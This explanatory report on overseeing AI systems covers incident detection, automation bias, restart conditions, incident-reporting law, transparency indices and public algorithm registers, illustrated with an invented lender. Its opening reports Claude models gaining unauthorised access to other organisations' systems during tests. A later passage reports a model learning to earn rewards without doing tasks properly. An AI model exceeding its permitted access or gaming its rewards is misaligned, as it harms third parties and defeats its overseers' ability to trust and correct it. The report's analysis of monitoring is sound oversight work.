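Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). That search missed the transcripts of the fourth incident, which dated from January, and Anthropic identified it only after finding them in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

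One reason for such delays is that companies often check only part of their records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common error happens, but badly for finding a rare one. A company that reviews a random 5 percent of its transcripts has a 95 percent chance of missing a single bad one. Even if there are ten bad transcripts, it has about a 60 percent chance of missing them all.

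### Whether people catch the errors

Much of the law on oversight assumes that a person who sees a wrong output will recognise it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the advice was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

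Those figures shouldn't be applied directly to loan officers, who do different work. But they are a reason not to rely on oversight alone, because even the experts accepted or were misled by wrong advice in more than half the cases.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This suggests that a loan officer is most useful when they have information the formula leaves out, such as an applicant's savings, and least useful for checking thousands of routine scores.

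People can also overrule a correct alarm. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Volume makes oversight harder. In the scan of 481 million transcripts, a first filter flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Reviewing those at one minute each would take about 85 people a full year, so Anthropic used Claude for the second stage. Using a model was reasonable, but it means people never see the cases the model wrongly clears. A company that does this should also have people check a random sample of the cleared cases.

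A company therefore has to test oversight like any other safeguard. The draft standard on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The invented lender could plant known errors among a month's scores, as it would to test its appeal reviewers. If its officers find only 15 of 50 planted errors, the lender shouldn't describe their review as the main protection against bad decisions.

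### Fallback, repair and restarting

A company can stop a system safely only if it has another way to do the work. Suppose the invented lender receives 120 applications a day and a loan officer needs 20 minutes for each, so one officer can handle 24. If the lender stops its formula and has two officers, 72 applications go unanswered each day, and 360 people are waiting after five days. A manager who expects that backlog will hesitate to stop the formula. The lender should therefore train more staff in advance or decide which applications come first.

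Another option is to go back to an earlier version. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. This works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. An older version of the lender's formula would still accept a yearly income in the monthly field.

The company should write its conditions for restarting before it needs them, because pressure to resume grows with every day of lost business. For the invented lender, they could be:

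1. Staff have found the cause and can reproduce the failure.
2. The repaired formula passes the original tests and a new one for this failure.
3. Results are acceptable for each group of applicants, as well as on average.
4. Somebody who didn't build or repair the formula has approved the restart.
5. The lender has identified the customers it treated wrongly and started to contact them.

Some AI developers have begun to set such conditions. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems and reinstated those only once they were fixed. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or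 nuclear power.

In both cases, the company that wants to resume also decides whether it has met the conditions. For a small lender, agreement from an independent colleague may be enough, but an outside reviewer should have to agree if the model could do serious harm outside the company.

### Retiring a system

A company should retire a system that it can't repair at a reasonable cost or that nobody understands any more. It may also be forced to retire one. If the supplier withdraws the model behind the invented lender's chatbot, the lender has to move to another model, and its old test results no longer apply.

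Switching a system off is only part of retiring it. Before the invented lender retires its scoring formula, it should find out what else uses the scores. If the marketing department still uses customers' last scores to choose who receives offers, the formula still affects who gets credit, although nobody is monitoring it any more. The lender also has to keep the formula, its versions and its logs for as long as customers can challenge old decisions. It should also cancel the chatbot's access to customer records, since nobody would be monitoring the unused connection.

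The replacement needs its own monitoring from the first day. For a few weeks the lender could run the old and new formulas side by side, use only one for actual decisions, and have staff examine the cases where the results differ.

### Reporting incidents

Companies can also learn from one another's failures if they report them. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The false tip in Philadelphia was probably closer to a hazard, because it never reached an investigator. In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting incidents, with 29 criteria covering matters such as the harm, the system and the setting. The framework would let authorities in different countries compare the reports they receive, though it doesn't oblige anyone to report.

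The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline shortens to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

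Fundamental rights is the category that matters most for the invented lender, which will face this duty in practice from December 2027. Suppose an updated formula treats months of parental leave as missed payments and so wrongly refuses many more women than men. That could be unlawful discrimination and therefore a serious incident. If the lender's chatbot falsely promises someone a loan, the duty doesn't apply, because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

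The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors badly can take months to discover one and still report it on time. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, since it gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A reporting deadline protects people only if the law also requires companies to look for problems. The AI Act separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but it sets no time within which they must notice a failure.

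Reporting rules also do little to prepare anyone for an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China requires incident reports but has developed few measures to reduce catastrophic risks in advance.

Events in 2026 give some evidence that publishing incidents helps other companies find their own. Anthropic began the July search that uncovered its first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Under the AI Act, a provider reports to an authority and doesn't have to publish the report, so a competitor with the same fault might never learn of the incident. Authorities could reduce that problem by publishing short summaries in the OECD's format, without company names or any details that would help an attacker.

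## Judging whether a company or government has kept its commitments

Companies send their incident reports to an authority, so customers, journalists and investors rarely see them. Outsiders have to judge a company by what it publishes and what other people find out about it. That evidence can be about what the company discloses, what procedures it follows or how well its systems work. Most public tools for judging companies cover disclosure and procedures.

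### The questions in the Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI has had a reporting framework since February 2025. The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance, marking AI content, safety research and benefits to society.

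Most of the questions concern what an organisation does. For example, it should describe how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development, and state whether it publishes documents on capabilities and limitations. It has to list the kinds of test results it makes public but doesn't have to give the results. The words "explainability" and "robustness" appear in only one question, on research and investment. A company could therefore answer all 39 questions without revealing whether it can explain a decision to a customer or how much worse its system performs when conditions change.

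Suppose the invented lender wrote in the questionnaire that it tests its scoring formula every year, including for errors in stated income. That answer would be true whether the errors changed 3 percent of decisions or 30 percent.

Organisations have to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they don't check the substance of its answers. The OECD may delist an organisation that gave false information or acted contrary to its report, but somebody else would probably have to discover the problem first.

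The reports may also contain little that is new. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for organisations that plan to report, includes an account by KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company. KDDI used a generative model to draft its answers from public sources in seconds, and staff then checked them. This was efficient and avoided leaking secrets, but a report written this way mainly collects what the company has already published.

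### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed reports from 20 organisations and found that many used red teaming. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Large technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole. Companies that sell to consumers often published model cards, while those that sell to businesses informed their clients mainly through contracts. An earlier OECD summary, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, found that disclosure of training data was inconsistent, especially among suppliers to businesses.

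Several participants said writing the report had helped them internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This may be the best-supported benefit so far, since participants could observe it directly.

The other findings are weaker evidence because they describe what organisations wrote about themselves, and a company that mentions red teaming may do it badly. The organisations also volunteered, and a company with poor practices has good reason not to, so the results don't show what is normal in the industry.

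The reports are also hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on specific models, and one concentrated on its models, so a reader comparing two reports may be comparing one company's overall practices with another's models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took mixed or other approaches. Several marked multiple questions as "not applicable".

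The loose format did help attract a wide range of participants. Three of the 24 had fewer than ten employees and might not have taken part if they had needed to fill in a form designed for a company the size of Microsoft.

### The objection to ranking

Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports. They told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty and deter organisations from taking part. Ema and colleagues similarly advise readers to treat an admission that something is "not yet implemented" as a sign of honesty.

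The objection is reasonable if a ranking rewards good results. Suppose one lender measures how often typing errors change decisions near its pass mark and reports 15 percent, while another has never measured it and reports nothing. A ranking that deducted points for high error rates would favour the second lender. But a ranking could instead give credit for publishing the figure, however bad it is. An honest company also gains little when reports can't be compared, because investors and customers can't easily tell it from a vague one.

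It would be better for every organisation in the same role to answer the same factual questions, with no total score. Readers could then make the comparisons that matter to them, and would notice if a company left an answer blank.

### Who has reported since

The OECD (2026) took a step in that direction on 28 May, when it launched version 2.0 of the framework. The new version distinguishes model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for Japanese participants from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, notes that version 2.0 combines multiple-choice answers with free text. This should make reports easier to compare, although a multiple-choice answer still doesn't show how well a safeguard works.

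The OECD's public list had 60 reports from 44 organisations by 19 November 2026. Of the reports, 25 dated from 2025 and 35 had appeared since the start of October. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Newcomers included Cohere, a Canadian model developer, and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris.

The list also shows who has not reported. Of the 57 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch, fewer than half had a new report on the list. The French developer Mistral AI had pledged but not reported. Amazon and SoftBank had also pledged, but their only reports were more than 12 months old, and the pilot rules required one every year. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. The OECD will use the reports it received by 1 September in its next analysis, according to its *Hiroshima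 AI Reporting Framework*.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

Since 2023, academics in the United States have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score the companies that develop foundation models (another name for general-purpose models). The index doesn't depend on companies volunteering. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and most recent edition.

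The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it discloses enough information about. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as enough, and an example. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. The others concern the model itself and what happens after release.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these prepared their own transparency reports. For the other six, the researchers collected public information with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could respond to their scores and clarify their practices.

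IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the models' effects. Most published some test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorised answers.

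Suppliers earn points for disclosure, so one that reports that its model gives wrong answers 20 percent of the time gets the same credit as one that reports 2 percent. Every indicator also counts equally, but the hypothetical lender cares much more about a model's limitations than about the energy used to train it, so it should check the individual indicators when choosing a supplier.

### How far transparency really fell

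The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which many summaries shorten to 40. But the two editions covered different companies. Nine appear in both:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
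| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

The average score of the nine companies that stayed in the index fell by about 6 points. The other 11 points of the 17-point overall drop came from changes in which companies were included. Five companies that left had averaged 63 in 2024, and the four that joined averaged about 22.

Even the 6-point figure may overstate the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, states that the researchers added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Measuring this effect would require rescoring the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules.

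A company's score also depends on whether it prepares a report. In 2024 companies had to submit reports, and they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Mistral didn't prepare a report in 2025, which may explain part of its 37-point fall, but probably not all of it, because Anthropic didn't prepare one either and lost only 5 points.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not a year later. Seven of the nine companies lost points. The evidence supports a modest decline at most of these companies and a steep one at two or three, but not the claim that a typical developer cut its disclosures by almost a third.

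The scores also offer some evidence on whether rankings change behaviour. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking can put pressure on the worst performers but won't lead the rest to disclose much more.

### Test results that outsiders can compare

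Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, checked whether developers had published results for seven leading models on nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of responsible AI, which cover matters such as bias, factual accuracy and resistance to misuse. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 on responsible AI, three of which were for Claude Opus 4.5.

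Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the exact count is out of date. The count also doesn't show that developers skipped this testing. Stanford HAI points out that they run internal evaluations and red teaming but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. This lets a company choose to report the tests on which its model looks best.

Developers can partly defend the lack of common measures, because some properties depend on how a system is used. A measure of fairness that works for recruitment may not suit a hospital. The defence is weaker for jailbreak resistance, which developers could measure in much the same way for every chatbot. For explainability, Stanford HAI found that the standardised data needed to track progress don't exist, so nobody can currently show whether AI systems as a whole have become more explainable since governments adopted the OECD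 principles.

Incident databases can reveal failures that companies don't publicise. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically, counted 435 in January 2026. The totals differ so much because the two databases collect incidents differently, and an increase can reflect more news coverage as well as more harm. Neither database would be likely to include a case in which a small lender wrongly refused a few hundred applicants, so a company's absence from them is weak evidence that its systems work.

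### What the OECD.AI Index measures

The OECD has a separate instrument for governments, the OECD.AI Index, and published its technical paper on 19 February (OECD, 2026). The index combines 28 indicators and currently covers only OECD members, so it omits non-member adherents such as Saudi Arabia.

The index has five components, one for each of the Recommendation's policy recommendations to governments. The OECD lists these as investing in research, building an inclusive AI ecosystem, shaping governance and policy, preparing workers, and cooperating internationally. Principles 1.3 and 1.4, which cover transparency and robustness, are in the other half of the Recommendation, so the index does not score countries on either.

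The component on governance and policy comes closest to measuring whether commitments are kept. It could serve as a partial proxy if, for instance, it recorded whether a country has rules on AI. But even a perfect record of a country's rules on explaining decisions wouldn't show whether its lenders follow them.

A total score can also hide the part a reader cares about. Suppose two countries receive the following component scores out of 100, and all five count equally:

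| Component | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 90 | 70 |
| Ecosystem | 90 | 70 |
| Governance and policy | 20 | 70 |
| Workers | 80 | 70 |
| International cooperation | 70 | 70 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

The averages are the same, although Country A has done very little to govern AI. The OECD also estimates some missing values, so part of a country's score may not come from direct observation.

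The OECD acknowledges most of these limits. It says the index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation, and advises care in comparing one year with the next. An official can use the index to see where a country lags behind similar ones, but it can't show whether a government has kept its commitments.

Civil society groups are more willing to pass judgement. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) uses 12 metrics to rate and rank countries on how well their AI policies fit democratic values. Such a ranking is easier to use in a political argument, but it depends on the group's view of good policy.

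The OECD also formally reviews how adherents have carried out the principles. One review was due to the OECD Council in 2024, five years after the principles were adopted. If the same interval applies from the May 2024 revision, the next would be due by May 2029.

### Public registers of algorithms

A public register lets outsiders see some of the ways a government uses AI. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body states who is responsible for a tool it uses, what the tool does, what data it relies on, how staff use its output and what risks it poses.

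In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to use the standard. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal directly with the public, with exemptions for matters such as national security.

Compliance started slowly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 records that January. It has grown since then, but readers cannot tell much about compliance from the number of records unless they know how many tools should be on the register.

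Outsiders can estimate that number if they have a second, independent list. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, has compiled one, partly through freedom of information requests. Suppose an official register has 60 tools, researchers find 40 by other means, and 15 tools are on both lists. The register then includes 15 of the researchers' 40, or 37.5 percent. If it covers the same share of all tools, the total is

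60 / 0.375 = 160

and about 100 are missing from the register. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. Well-known tools are probably more likely to be on both, in which case the true number missing would be even higher.

Researchers should also check what each record contains. A record that describes a tool in general terms and gives no error rate adds to the count, but people whose benefits depend on the tool can't use the record to judge it.

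### What each method could detect

The invented lender shows how the four main methods of oversight differ:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Gaps that an organisation admits | False or vague answers | The lender reports that it tests for income errors, without the result |
| Outside scoring | Information that a company has withheld or withdrawn | False statements, and poor performance that the company discloses | A researcher notices that the lender publishes no figure for people near the pass mark |
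| Audit | Claims that the records or a repeated test contradict | Anything outside the agreed scope or after the audit | An auditor repeats the test and finds that 15 percent of those decisions change |
| Enforcement | Facts that a company would never volunteer | Cases that nobody reports or the authority can't afford to investigate | An authority demands results for men and women and finds discrimination |

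The quality of an audit depends on its scope. An auditor who checks only management procedures, as for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would not find the 15 percent. The company usually pays the auditor and may help decide what the audit covers, so it helps to read the scope before the conclusion.

Enforcement is in principle the strongest method, because an authority can compel a company to hand over evidence and can fine it. In practice, its effect depends on how likely the authority is to investigate. Suppose proper testing would cost a lender €40,000 a year, the fine for neglecting it is €300,000, and the authority inspects 2 percent of lenders each year. The expected fine is €6,000 a year, so a lender that cares only about money would skip the tests. Testing would be cheaper only if the chance of an inspection exceeded about 13 percent.

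An authority can rarely inspect many companies at random, but complaints, outside research and companies' own reports can help it choose which ones to inspect. A refused applicant who receives a proper explanation is better able to make a useful complaint, and a researcher who finds a suspicious gap in a company's reports can alert the authority. When a company makes a specific public claim, an investigator can try to disprove it.

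If nobody has set a threshold for robustness, none of the four methods can supply one, and the lender can still call its formula robust.

### A checklist for a sceptical reader

Someone who reads that a company or government follows the OECD principles can ask:

1. Which clause does the claim concern, and in which edition of the principles?
2. Is the evidence about a document, a procedure or a result?
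3. If there is a figure, which cases does it cover, and who chose the measure?
4. Which version of the system does it describe, and when did the test take place?
5. Who checked the claim, who paid them, and what were they allowed to see?
6. If a score has changed, are the questions and the organisations the same as last time?
7. What do complaints, court cases and independent lists contain that the official account leaves out?
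8. What would happen to the organisation if the claim were false?

Suppose the invented lender's website says its AI is "regularly tested for robustness in line with the OECD AI Principles". This partly answers the first question and suggests that the lender has a testing procedure. A reader who wants to know whether the formula would treat them correctly can write to the lender for the test report.
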